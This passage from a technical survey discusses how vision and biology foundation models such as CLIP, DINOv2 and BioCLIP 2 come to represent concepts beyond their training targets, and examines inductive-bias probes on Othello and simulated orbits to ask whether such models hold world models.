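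Probes on images of single words gave similar results. Karki and colleagues tested whether probes could recover a word's letters and length from the activations. Longer words also take up more space, so for length they subtracted the score of a probe on blank rectangles of the same width. The probes did well on both properties for all three encoders. They did well on meaning, such as whether a word names an animal, a tool or a vehicle, only for CLIP, and again mainly in the deepest layers.

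Even in CLIP, a word might match a photograph because of a few familiar letters. As a check, the team paired 90 of the object names with an unrelated word one letter away, such as "horse" with "house" and "goose" with "noose". For each photograph, they calculated

$$\Delta = \cos(E_{\text{name}}, E_{\text{photo}}) - \cos(E_{\text{lookalike}}, E_{\text{photo}})$$

where each $E$ is an embedding and a higher cosine means greater similarity. If a photograph of a horse has a similarity of 0.30 to "horse" and 0.24 to "house", $\Delta$ is 0.06. In CLIP, a gap in favour of the correct name opened only in the deepest layers. The other two encoders showed no such gap. CLIP also matched phrases such as "3 apples" and "tiny orange" to the right pictures more often than chance, though still not very often, and it was worst at phrases about position.

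The largest Web-DINO, however, with 7 billion parameters and 8 billion images seen in training, showed clear transfer between words and photographs in its deep layers and began to favour correct names over lookalikes. An encoder can therefore learn some links between words and things without captions. Size alone may not explain this, since increasing it from 300 million to 2 billion parameters on the same data had little effect on transfer. But the largest model was also trained differently, and no experiment has separated the effects of size and training.

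The team also tested the Web-DINO encoders trained on filtered images, which linked words to photographs only slightly better than the unfiltered one. In the unfiltered encoder with 2 billion parameters, word recognition improved in the middle layers but declined towards the last layer, and training on images with text largely prevented the decline. Fan and colleagues gave the language model only the activations from the last layer, so filtering may have raised the scores on text questions partly by preserving information that the unfiltered encoder computed and then lost. Giving the language model activations from a middle layer would test this.

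### What the objective and the data explain

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO encoders with the same architecture on the same 10 million images to separate the effect of captions from that of data. The two classified ImageNet objects about equally well (65.8% and 66.4%). When each was connected to a language model, CLIP answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly and DINO answered 40.0%. Captions therefore help with reading when the images are the same. On documents and charts, both scored about 33%, perhaps because neither had seen enough images to do well.

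The experiments used different questions and very different amounts of data, so the 7.5-point advantage from captions and the 13.6 points that Web-DINO gained from filtering do not show whether captions or filtering matters more. At the largest scale that Fan and colleagues tested, Web-DINO caught up with CLIP on questions about text and charts.

Results also differ among objectives that use only images. Fan and colleagues trained masked autoencoders on the same web images as Web-DINO, and the autoencoders did better on text and charts at every size tested. With 1 billion parameters, they averaged 26.5, compared with 23.3 for Web-DINO. This may be because filling in a hidden part of a sign requires the shapes of letters, whereas Web-DINO can often match two crops of an image without using the writing in it.

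Whatever its training objective, a model can learn to read only if its images contain writing, and ordinary photographs contain more than one might expect. *MultiModal Code-Switching* (2026) reports that in several training sets, between 10.0% and 30.8% of objects cut out of images had legible text on them. Training a vision-language model to match such cut-outs with descriptions improved its reading, although none of the data was meant to teach reading. Medical images may have a similar effect. Hufe and colleagues found that printed words were easier to read from the activations of a CLIP model for X-rays than from those of one for skin lesions. They suggest this is because X-rays often have an "R" marking the patient's right side.

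CLIP can learn what a written word means from captions, because it is trained to match both a photograph of a horse and a picture of the word "horse" with text that mentions horses. The largest Web-DINO must have learned to link written words to objects in some other way. It may have learned from web images that show a word beside the thing it names, as on a cereal box or a labelled diagram. If one crop contains the word and another contains the object, Web-DINO's objective pulls their embeddings together. Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to remove training images that show a word together with its object, keep images that show only one of them, and check whether the transfer disappears.

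## Abstract concepts and unlabelled traits in image encoders

An abstract feature in an image encoder responds to one meaning across images that look very different, such as a photograph of a wrecked car and a cartoon of a plane crash. Similarly, a model that links a photograph of a horse to the written word "horse" has grouped them by meaning, because they look nothing alike.

Testing for such a feature takes two steps. The first is to change the style but keep the meaning, for example by turning the photograph of the wreck into a pencil sketch, and the feature should stay active. The second is to keep the appearance similar but change the meaning, for example by showing an undamaged car of the same colour from the same angle, and the feature should switch off. A feature for cars would pass only the first step, and a feature for crumpled metal in photographs would pass only the second.

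*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the first step that covers many object classes at once. Linear classifiers were trained to recognise the classes from SAE features of ImageNet photographs, then tested on pencil sketches and artistic renditions. The paper reports that the features remained useful for recognising the classes in these images. However, a classifier draws on many features, so it can succeed even if no single feature responds consistently to a class across styles. The paper also found features that respond to several classes within one broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind. Members of such a category, such as breeds of dog, tend to look alike, so these features may be responding to shared appearance rather than to the category itself.

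### Countries and accidents in CLIP

Stevens and colleagues looked for individual abstract features by browsing two SAEs trained on ImageNet photographs, one for CLIP and one for DINOv2. In CLIP they found features for countries. One responds to Brazilian imagery. Another responds to symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV of France. A third responds strongly to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not to the Belgian flag, which has nearly the same three colours as the German one.

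The French portrait and the Belgian flag are near misses, images that look right but have the wrong meaning. They make it unlikely that the features respond to old portraits or to stripes of black, red and yellow. But each near miss is evidence against only the explanation it was chosen to test. For example, street scenes and posters often contain writing, and CLIP can recognise text, so a country feature might respond partly to the language of the writing. Covering the writing would test this.

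CLIP also has a feature for accidents, which responds to crashed planes, photographs of car crashes and cartoons of collisions. The closest feature in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to all of these, and the ImageNet images that activated it most did not show crashes. DINOv2 instead had features for particular visual signs of an accident, such as crumpled metal. The team found a candidate Brazil feature in DINOv2, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

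The lamps are good evidence against that one candidate, because a feature for Brazil should not respond most strongly to lamps. They are weaker evidence that DINOv2 as a whole lacks the concept. ImageNet's classes are kinds of object, so few of its photographs are likely to show Brazilian symbols, and SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. The SAE for CLIP learned from the same photographs and found the concept, which suggests it is more prominent in CLIP than in DINOv2. But DINOv2 could still encode it across several features. A linear probe trained to separate Brazilian scenes from similar scenes elsewhere would be a fairer test.

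Stevens and colleagues also chose their examples by hand, and chose the SAE settings by looking at the resulting features. Their examples show that CLIP has some features of this kind, but not how many CLIP or DINOv2 has.

### Words and textures that pass for meanings

Training on captions can also lead a model to group images that share only a word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes SAEs that arrange features in a hierarchy from general to specific. One such SAE, applied to CLIP's embeddings, placed swimming pools and billiards tables together under "pool". The two look different, as the first half of the definition requires, but they share no meaning. A picture of Brazil nuts would therefore be a useful near miss for testing the Brazil feature, as would a picture of a crash cymbal for the accident feature.

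A feature can also depend on much less of the image than its name implies. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a CLIP feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of its fur. They propose a way to measure this:

1. Take two crops of the same image, one shifted by a single patch, so that most patches appear in both.
2. Record where the feature is active among the shared patches in each crop.
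3. Calculate how far the activity in one crop would have to move to match the other.
4. Divide by the diagonal of the shared area, and average over the five images that activate the feature most.

If the crops share a 13 × 13 grid of patches, the grid's diagonal is about 18.4 patches, so a feature whose activity moves 4.6 patches on average scores 0.25. A feature that stays on the same fur scores 0. Features that depend on the wider image tend to move, because even a small shift changes which patches CLIP uses to store image-wide information. Ro and colleagues removed features from CLIP's activations and found that the stable ones mostly carried fine spatial detail, while the unstable ones mostly carried information about the scene.

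If the accident feature scored near zero, it would more likely be detecting some local sign of damage. But a high score would not show that the feature is abstract, because the lighting of a photograph is also a property of the whole image.

### Do captions cause the difference?

Stevens and colleagues attribute CLIP's abstract features to its captions. This is plausible, since people may use the word "crash" to caption both a news photograph and a cartoon, and CLIP's training pulls both images towards that word. DINOv2 trained without captions, so it had no such link between the images. But the two models also learned from different images, so comparing them cannot show whether the captions or the images explain the difference.

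The CLIP and DINO encoders that Liu and colleagues trained on the same 10 million images avoid this confound. The team searched for pairs of images that were very similar in one encoder (cosine above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). Pairs similar only in CLIP shared a type of object or some written text, often in different styles, while those similar only in DINO shared colours or a visual style. The caption explanation predicts this difference, although the published pairs are only illustrations.

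The team backed them up with two small measurements. They calculated the average similarity between images of different letters and digits, and between images of different repeating patterns, such as grids and dots. A lower average means the encoder separates the images more.

| Images compared | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and digits | 0.713 | 0.877 |
| Repeating patterns | 0.497 | 0.478 |

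Liu and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more sensitive to meaning and DINO to visual structure. The difference in the second row is too small to be much evidence on its own. Comparing similarities between encoders is also risky, because one may spread all its embeddings more widely than the other. Comparing the rows within each encoder avoids this problem. Both encoders separate patterns better than letters, but the gap is 0.399 for DINO and only 0.216 for CLIP, so DINO seems to favour patterns more.

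Telling "A" from "B" does not require abstraction, so a closer test would be whether an encoder treats a capital "A" and a small "a" as more alike than two different letters with similar shapes.

The two encoders scored similarly on ImageNet, but CLIP was much better at classifying car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), while DINO was slightly better at flowers. Captions evidently change what an encoder learns from the same images, perhaps because people who post a photograph of a car often name the model. But these tests require distinguishing between things that look alike, whereas an abstract feature has to respond to things that look very different.

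The obvious next experiment is to train SAEs on these two encoders and search each for features like those for Brazil and accidents. Even if only CLIP had them, captions might not be essential at a larger scale, since the largest Web-DINO learned to link some written words to photographs without captions.

### A larger DINOv2 dictionary

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2 in more detail. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on 1.4 million ImageNet images, with an average of eight features active at each position. To make the features more stable across training runs, they required each feature's direction to be a mixture of real activations. The reconstructions captured more than 88% of the variance.

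They then examined which features matter when a linear model uses DINOv2's activations to name an object, label image regions or estimate depth. A feature's importance for an output is its average activation multiplied by its effect on that output. A feature with an average activation of 0.5 and an effect of 2 has an importance of 1, while a rarely active feature with an average activation of 0.01 and an effect of 20 has an importance of only 0.2.

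For several animals, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was what the team calls an "Elsewhere" detector. It is active across much of the image except on the animal, but it switched off when the researchers masked the animal. It therefore responds to a patch of grass only if there is a rabbit elsewhere in the picture.

Fel and colleagues interpret this as a kind of logic, in which a patch carries the information that the object exists but is not in that patch. The SAE may be partly responsible, because it allows only about eight features to be active at each position. On the rabbit itself, features for ears and fur might crowd out one that means "this image contains a rabbit". Measuring the activations along that feature's direction, without the limit of eight, would show whether the signal really disappears on the animal.

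"Elsewhere" detectors show that naming a feature from the patches that activate it most strongly can be misleading. Those patches would show grass or carpet, so a person would reasonably call the feature "background".

The 50 most important features for labelling regions all follow the edges of objects. For depth, Fel and colleagues edited images to remove some visual cues and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded how the 100 most important features changed. Most fell into three groups:

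- Some respond to perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance.
- Some respond to shadows and gradual changes in light.
- Some respond to boundaries between areas of fine and coarse detail, as between a sharp foreground and a blurred background.

DINOv2 was trained without depth labels, so these depth cues are non-target concepts. The team changed the cues directly, which gives better evidence for the features than collecting the images that activate them most strongly. This evidence shows that depth estimates can draw on the features, but the linear model that makes the estimates was added to DINOv2 and was not part of its training.

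DINOv2 also has four positions called registers, which do not correspond to any patch and where the network can store information about the whole image. Hundreds of features are active only in the registers. Judging by the images that activate them, these features respond to illumination, motion blur, reflections from water, lens effects and artistic style. They are the opposite of the accident feature, since they respond to a shared appearance across different subjects.

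DINOv2's training objective may favor features for lighting and motion blur because two crops of a photograph share these properties, just as two crops of a tissue slide share a stain. Unlike the names of the depth cues, the names of these features are based only on example images. Adding motion blur to sharp photographs would be a simple way to check whether the motion blur feature responds to it.

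Whether DINOv2 has an accident feature remains open, and Fel and colleagues do not discuss it. They suggest, however, that looking for a single direction for a concept may be misguided. In their view, DINOv2 represents a patch by its closeness to several typical examples at once, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. A concept would then be a region of activation space, and an SAE could split it into unrecognisable pieces.

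### BioCLIP 2 on habitats, traits and diseases

The captions used for CLIP can mention almost anything, including countries and crashes. The organism images used for BioCLIP 2 come only with names, which makes it a stricter test of what a narrow objective can produce. Gu and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and fitted simple classifiers or clustering methods to its embeddings for five tests:

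- FishNet asks nine yes-or-no questions about a fish's habitat and ecological role. An answer counts only if all nine are right.
- NeWT consists of 164 two-way choices about photographs of nature, on subjects such as appearance, behaviour and context.
- AwA2 asks for 85 traits of an animal. The classifier trains on 45 kinds of animal and is tested on five others.
- Herbarium 19 requires sorting plant specimens into species, some of them new.
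- PlantDoc asks for the plant and its disease from a photograph of leaves, after one labelled example of each class.

The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | FishNet | NeWT | AwA2 | Herbarium 19 | PlantDoc | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 27.9 | 83.4 | 61.6 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 42.7 |
| DINOv2 | 37.4 | 83.7 | 48.6 | 28.1 | 38.6 | 47.3 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 39.8 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 57.5 |

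BioCLIP 2 did best on every test, but its mean score overstates its lead on tasks other than identifying species, because the mean includes Herbarium 19, a species identification test where its gain over CLIP was largest. Without Herbarium 19, BioCLIP 2's mean lead shrinks from 14.8 points to 10.9 over CLIP, and from 10.2 to 7.6 over DINOv2. DINOv2, which was trained without names or captions, was only about two points behind on fish habitats and plant diseases, so much of the information these two tests require is available without training on species.

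A classifier may also be able to answer many of the questions just by recognising the species. Habitat is a trait of the species, so if the same species appears in both the training and test images, the classifier can learn which species live in fresh water. Better species recognition would then raise the score even if the embeddings contained nothing else about habitat. PlantDoc has a similar weakness, because identifying the plant rules out most of the answers.

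A photograph's background may also help, because divers photograph many sea fish underwater, while anglers photograph many river fish on land. To separate these explanations, researchers could hold out whole families of fish and cut the fish out of their backgrounds.

AwA2 comes closer to such a test because it uses different animals for training and testing. On AwA2, BioCLIP 2 beat CLIP by 7.9 points and DINOv2 by 20.9. But five kinds of animal are a small sample, and the classifier can do well by treating a new animal like its nearest relative in the training set.

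The same research institute has since released BioCLIP 2.5 Huge, a larger encoder trained on 233 million images. Imageomics' *Vision Foundation Models* reports that it improves on BioCLIP 2 by 8.7% on FishNet and 5.7% on species classification. Since both the encoder and the dataset grew, the comparison does not show which change helped.

### Darwin's finches

Gu and colleagues' best-known example is Darwin's finches, related Galápagos birds whose beaks suit different foods. Warbler finches have small beaks for picking insects off leaves, and ground finches have large ones for cracking seeds. In a two-dimensional plot of BioCLIP 2's embeddings, the birds line up by beak size, whereas in CLIP's embeddings, warbler finches and tree finches are mixed together.

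BioCLIP 2 may not have learned about beak size in particular. Warbler finches, tree finches and ground finches belong to different genera, and every full label includes the genus, so the training directly encourages the three groups to separate. Only their order is left to explain, and three groups placed at random along a line would be in order of beak size, in one direction or the other, one time in three.

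Gu and colleagues note that the order also matches the birds' ancestry, because warbler finches branched off first. And the plotting method, t-SNE, keeps close neighbours together but can distort the larger distances that the order depends on.

A more convincing test would use the embeddings themselves and many more birds. Researchers could predict beak size within each genus, or compare distant relatives that have evolved similar beaks. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than one from the original CLIP, since the beak is visible in most bird photographs.

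### Males, females and juveniles

Differences within a species are a better test than differences between species, because an adult and a juvenile have the same label. For life stage, Gu and colleagues used images from NeWT. For sex, they selected 81 bird species in which males and females look different, with 13,624 photographs in total. They ran two kinds of test on models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 50 million and 214 million organism images:

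- In the alignment test, a classifier learned to recognise species from females only, or from juveniles only, and then had to recognise males or adults.
- In the differentiation test, a classifier had to tell males from females, or adults from juveniles.

Both scores rose as the training data grew, despite a possible trade-off between them. Identical embeddings for males and females would make the first test easiest but the second impossible.

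To see how this could happen, the team measured the separation between the two groups, $A$ and $B$, with the Fisher ratio

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average embeddings of the groups and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure the spread within each. The ratio rose with more data. But the top and the bottom of the fraction both fell, and the bottom fell faster. Suppose the squared distance between males and females falls from 4 to 2 while the total spread falls from 8 to 2. The ratio doubles from 0.5 to 1, even though the sexes have moved closer together.

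Training therefore shrinks the difference between males and females, but it shrinks other variation within a species, perhaps from pose or lighting, even more. This explains how both tests can improve at once. The finding is more modest than the claim that training preserves the difference.

### What a difference within a species costs

Gu and colleagues' theorem concerns what a difference $\delta$ within a species, such as one due to sex, costs the training objective. Suppose an image of species $s$ has the embedding $\mu_s + \delta$, where $\mu_s$ is the species vector that BioCLIP 2 computes from the name. Let $w_k$ be the probability that the model would give to species $k$ if $\delta$ were zero, and let $\tau$ be the temperature, a number that sets how sharply the model favours the best match. The difference then changes the loss by

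$$\Delta = \ln\Big(\sum_k w_k\, e^{\mu_k \cdot \delta / \tau}\Big) - \frac{\mu_s \cdot \delta}{\tau}$$

The change is zero if $\delta$ is perpendicular to every species vector, however large $\delta$ is. It is also zero if $\delta$ has the same dot product with every species vector, because the two terms then cancel.

A variation in another direction usually raises the loss. Suppose the model gives the correct species a probability of 0.9 and a lookalike 0.1. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to the correct vector but $\mu_k \cdot \delta / \tau$ is 1 for the lookalike, the loss rises by $\ln(0.9 + 0.1e)$, or about 0.159. Training would reduce this part of $\delta$ and leave any part perpendicular to all the species vectors unchanged.

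The theorem itself is an approximation for small $\delta$, when the species are already well separated. The cost is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\Big(\sum_k w_k (\mu_k \cdot \delta)^2 - (\mu_s \cdot \delta)^2\Big)$$

which is again zero for a perpendicular $\delta$. But in this situation, nearly every small variation is cheap. If the probability of the correct species in the example rises to 0.999, the same $\delta$ costs only about 0.0017. The pressure to move sex into a perpendicular direction is therefore strongest while the model still confuses species, and it fades as training succeeds.

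The proof also leaves out the step where models of this kind scale every embedding to the same length before comparing it with the names. Because of this scaling, a large perpendicular difference slightly weakens the match with the correct species. The effect is small when the species are far apart, but it is not zero.

The theorem also conflicts somewhat with another part of the team's explanation. Classifiers often undergo neural collapse, in which all the images of a class end up at a single point. Gu and colleagues argue that BioCLIP 2 avoids this partly because related species have similar names, and therefore similar vectors, and partly because it has about 952,000 classes but only 768 dimensions. The theorem, however, assumes that species vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, which is least likely to be true of close relatives.

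### Measuring the overlap

To check whether differences within a species really are perpendicular, the team calculated an explained-variance ratio. This is the share of the within-species variation that lies in the space spanned by the species vectors:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert U^\top D \rVert_F^2}{\lVert D \rVert_F^2}$$

Each column of $D$ is the difference between, for example, the average male and the average female of one species. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the species vectors. The double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

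Suppose embeddings have three dimensions and the species vectors lie in the plane of the first two. The difference between males and females is (1, 0, 2) in one species and (0, 2, 4) in another.

- The parts in the species plane are (1, 0) and (0, 2), with squares adding up to 1 + 4 = 5.
- The squares of the full differences add up to 5 + 20 = 25.
- The ratio is 5/25 = 0.2, so 80% of the variation is perpendicular to the plane.

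Gu and colleagues found that the ratio fell as the training data grew, for both sex and life stage. This fall is more informative than the ratio itself, because a random difference would also be mostly perpendicular to the species vectors. The vectors of 81 species cover at most 81 of the 768 dimensions, so a random direction would have a ratio of about 81/768, or 0.11. The measured ratio applies only to the species in the test. If the team had used the vectors of all 952,000 classes, these could have filled the whole space, and the ratio would have been 1 whatever the model had learned.

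### What "emergent" means for BioCLIP 2

Gu and colleagues call these properties emergent, meaning that a model acquires them implicitly and that they go beyond its original objective. In that sense, almost any non-target concept is emergent. People also use the word for abilities that appear suddenly at a certain scale, but that meaning does not fit these results, because most scores rose steadily with the amount of data. The main exception was AwA2, where the model trained on 1 million images did worse than the original CLIP and models trained on larger datasets made up the loss.

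Some of the information in BioCLIP 2 came from the CLIP model it started from. On NeWT, where guessing would score about 50%, CLIP scored 83.4% and BioCLIP 2 scored 89.1%, so CLIP already had about 85% of BioCLIP 2's advantage over guessing. The share is much smaller for plant diseases, where CLIP scored 22.3% and BioCLIP 2 scored 40.4%.

A second possible source is the general image-caption pairs that the team mixed into training, a technique called replay. These captions may well mention a "male cardinal" or a "diseased leaf". In a smaller experiment with 10 million organism images, Gu and colleagues trained models with and without replay.

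| Model | FishNet | NeWT | AwA2 | Herbarium 19 | PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, before further training | 27.9 | 83.4 | 61.6 | 18.2 | 22.3 |
| 10 million organism images, no replay | 35.3 | 83.8 | 58.0 | 29.4 | 36.0 |
| 10 million organism images, with replay | 35.1 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 30.4 | 38.7 |
| BioCLIP 2, 214 million organism images, with replay | 39.8 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 40.4 |

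Training on organisms alone raised the mean of the five scores by 5.8 points, and adding replay raised it by only another 0.7. The gains on habitats and diseases therefore came mostly from the organism images and their names. The remaining 8.3 points came with the full training run, which used far more organism images but also more replay. The comparison leaves out the separate test for sex, so it doesn't show whether captions helped there.

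The names are a third source, since a full label reflects which species are related. A scientific name still includes the genus, so training on scientific names alone removed only the higher ranks. The small drop this caused on FishNet is therefore weak evidence that information about relatedness matters little.

BioCLIP 2's labels also include common names, and some of these include a trait. The name "freshwater drum" includes the fish's habitat, and the names of three of Darwin's finches, the small, medium and large ground finch, include their relative size. Removing the words for size and habitat from the common names would show how much those words contribute.

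Gu and colleagues also replaced the names with arbitrary class numbers and used an ordinary classification loss. This removed all the information in the words, and the results were worse on every test. However, they note that a classifier with 952,000 classes is hard to train, so the lower scores may reflect poor training as well as the missing words.

Sex and life stage remain the best candidates for traits that BioCLIP 2 did not learn from its labels. Variations within a species still separated when the labels were scientific names alone. The traits could still have come from the original CLIP or the replayed captions. Repeating the sex test without replay at each dataset size would show whether the improvement comes from the organism images.

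## Whether such concepts show a broader world model

Evo 2 arranges species by ancestry, BioCLIP 2 represents a bird's sex, and a pathology model represents a hospital's signature, though none of them was trained to do so. Such concepts alone don't show that a narrowly trained model has learned how its whole domain works, because a model can hold many correct concepts without connecting them.

### Lists, maps and world models

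A world model is an internal account of how a domain works that guides predictions in new situations, beyond stored correlations. It is like being able to use a map of a city to find a new route when a bridge closes, which takes more than memorising the street names or knowing how the streets connect.

Most inventories of features are lists, and they are often incomplete. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on two models of gene activity in single cells. Nearly half the features could not be interpreted by an immunologist or by automatic comparison with known biological pathways.

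The distances between species in Evo 2's phylogeny carry information that no single label does. The phylogeny would be part of a world model if Evo 2 used it on unfamiliar DNA, for example by placing a newly discovered bacterium near its relatives and predicting that its genes share their codon preferences. Goodfire's experiments did not test whether Evo 2 uses the phylogeny this way.

Many people use "world model" more loosely. Latent Space's *ESM*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Biohub's head of science, calls it a hype term, then defines it as a set of abstract patterns, learned without labels, that obey real-world rules, can be recombined, and predict things outside the training data. The last condition comes close to the strict definition. Biohub's software page, *A world model of protein biology*, uses the term for both an entire release of models and data and whatever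 ESMC has learned internally, which SAE features are supposed to reveal. A list of features could be enough to show a world model in that second sense.

### The argument and its first three premises

The case for a broader world model has four premises:

1. Training was narrow.
2. The model holds concepts outside its training target.
3. The model uses those concepts.
4. The concepts are joined in a structure that carries over to new problems.

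If all four are true, narrow training produced a broader world model.

The premise that these models were trained narrowly is true of their objectives but often not of their data. Evo 2 trained on genomes from all domains of life and ESMC on 2.8 billion protein sequences, while BioCLIP 2 started from a model that had already learned from captioned web images. A defender can reply that only the objective matters, since nobody trained these models to find those concepts. This reply saves the premise but weakens the conclusion, because a model that gains broad knowledge of life from data covering most of life has gone beyond its training task but not beyond its data.

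A critic can also object that many of the concepts are not outside the training task. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* explains that protein models come to represent "the hidden biological variables that determine which amino acids evolution chooses". A model needs some estimate of these hidden causes to do its task well.

Concepts that the objective does not need, such as a bird's sex in a species classifier, are the obvious reply because they best support the second premise, but they are also the least likely to satisfy the third and fourth. Training encourages a model to connect concepts that help with the task. Nothing in BioCLIP 2's training encourages it to connect a bird's sex to other concepts, because the objective allows that information only as long as it barely affects the species scores.

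Most of the evidence about whether models use these concepts comes from reading activations, which cannot establish that they do. Where researchers have intervened, they have often found that the output depends on the concept, as with blue feathers in a bird classifier built on CLIP and functional sites in RumiFold. The third premise is therefore true of some concepts in some models, and each case needs its own test.

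A model could use every concept on its list and still apply a separate rule of thumb to each. The fourth premise rules this out. It is the hardest premise to test because researchers first have to decide what the right structure would be.

### How an inductive bias probe works

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that can be used in domains where the right structure is known. The test relies on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. A physicist who sees a few measurements of a falling object will extend them in line with Newton's laws. A network that has learned those laws should do the same when it learns a new task from little data.

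For this test, a world model consists of a set of states and a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. In a board game, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the position on the board. The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a small set of inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
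4. Repeat with many new sets of random labels.

If the network's predictions depend on the state, two inputs with the same state should get the same label every time. Two inputs with different states should agree only as often as chance allows. With $m_D$ as the network fine-tuned on dataset $D$, the two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

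R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

If a counter starts at position 1 on a line, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it at position 2. If the fine-tuned network gives these sequences the same label in eight of ten datasets, the pair contributes 0.8 to R-IB. The sequence "right, right" ends at position 3, so its label should match the label for "right" only about half the time. A network that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

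Several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and an ordinary probe cannot show which one the network will use when it learns something new.

Vafa and colleagues applied this version of the test to a line with five positions and to the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move, then compared them with fresh copies without that training. In both domains, the trained networks nearly always predicted legal moves. In the scores below, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Each pair gives the fresh copy's score before the trained network's. LSTM and Mamba are networks that process a sequence step by step.

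| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |

On the line, LSTM and Mamba improved on both measures. On Othello, training made all three networks worse at distinguishing boards, and the transformer did not improve on the other measure either.

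On Othello, the networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. This makes sense because distinguishing boards that allow the same moves does little to help a network predict the next one. Networks with better scores on the two measures also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which player has more pieces.

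### Good orbits and a bad law of gravity

In their best-known experiment, the team used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems left out of training, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

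Under Newton's laws, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The team fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between each planet and the sun, which is

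$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The team supplied 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, and the transformer predicted the others poorly.

To find out what law the transformer was following, if any, they fine-tuned it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. This gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same method found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true states.

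The strange formulas are less informative than they seem, because symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find for any data, so inaccurate predictions can easily produce a different odd formula for each sample. The comparison model shows that the method works when the predictions are good. The more important result is that the transformer predicted forces poorly even though it predicted the orbits almost perfectly.

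Vafa and colleagues compare the transformer to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses and predicted them accurately without knowing about gravity. Newton's laws explain the ellipses and can also be used to calculate other quantities, such as the strength of the force. The transformer could predict orbits in new solar systems but failed when it had to predict something other than orbits, and this second kind of new problem matters most for the fourth premise.

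### Was the test fair?

One reply is that the transformer failed because of the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial embedding, so the transformer had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found from these embeddings that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear direction explained about 86% of the variance in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

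They studied the problem in a simpler case, a point that swings back and forth along a line. With $D$ training positions and $V$ bins, the error in the learned coordinates followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Keeping the error the same with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. Fewer bins help the network learn where the bins lie, but make its predictions coarser.

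Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as it fed its own predictions back in, which they reduced by adding noise to the inputs during training. The resulting network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. To get closer to Newton, they also restricted it to the most recent positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position follows approximately from the last two:

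$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3}$$

Here $M$ is the sun's mass, and the last term is the effect of gravity. A network that receives a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve to it and extend the curve. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues report that when the network received only a few positions, which left little of the curve to fit, it developed representations of force.

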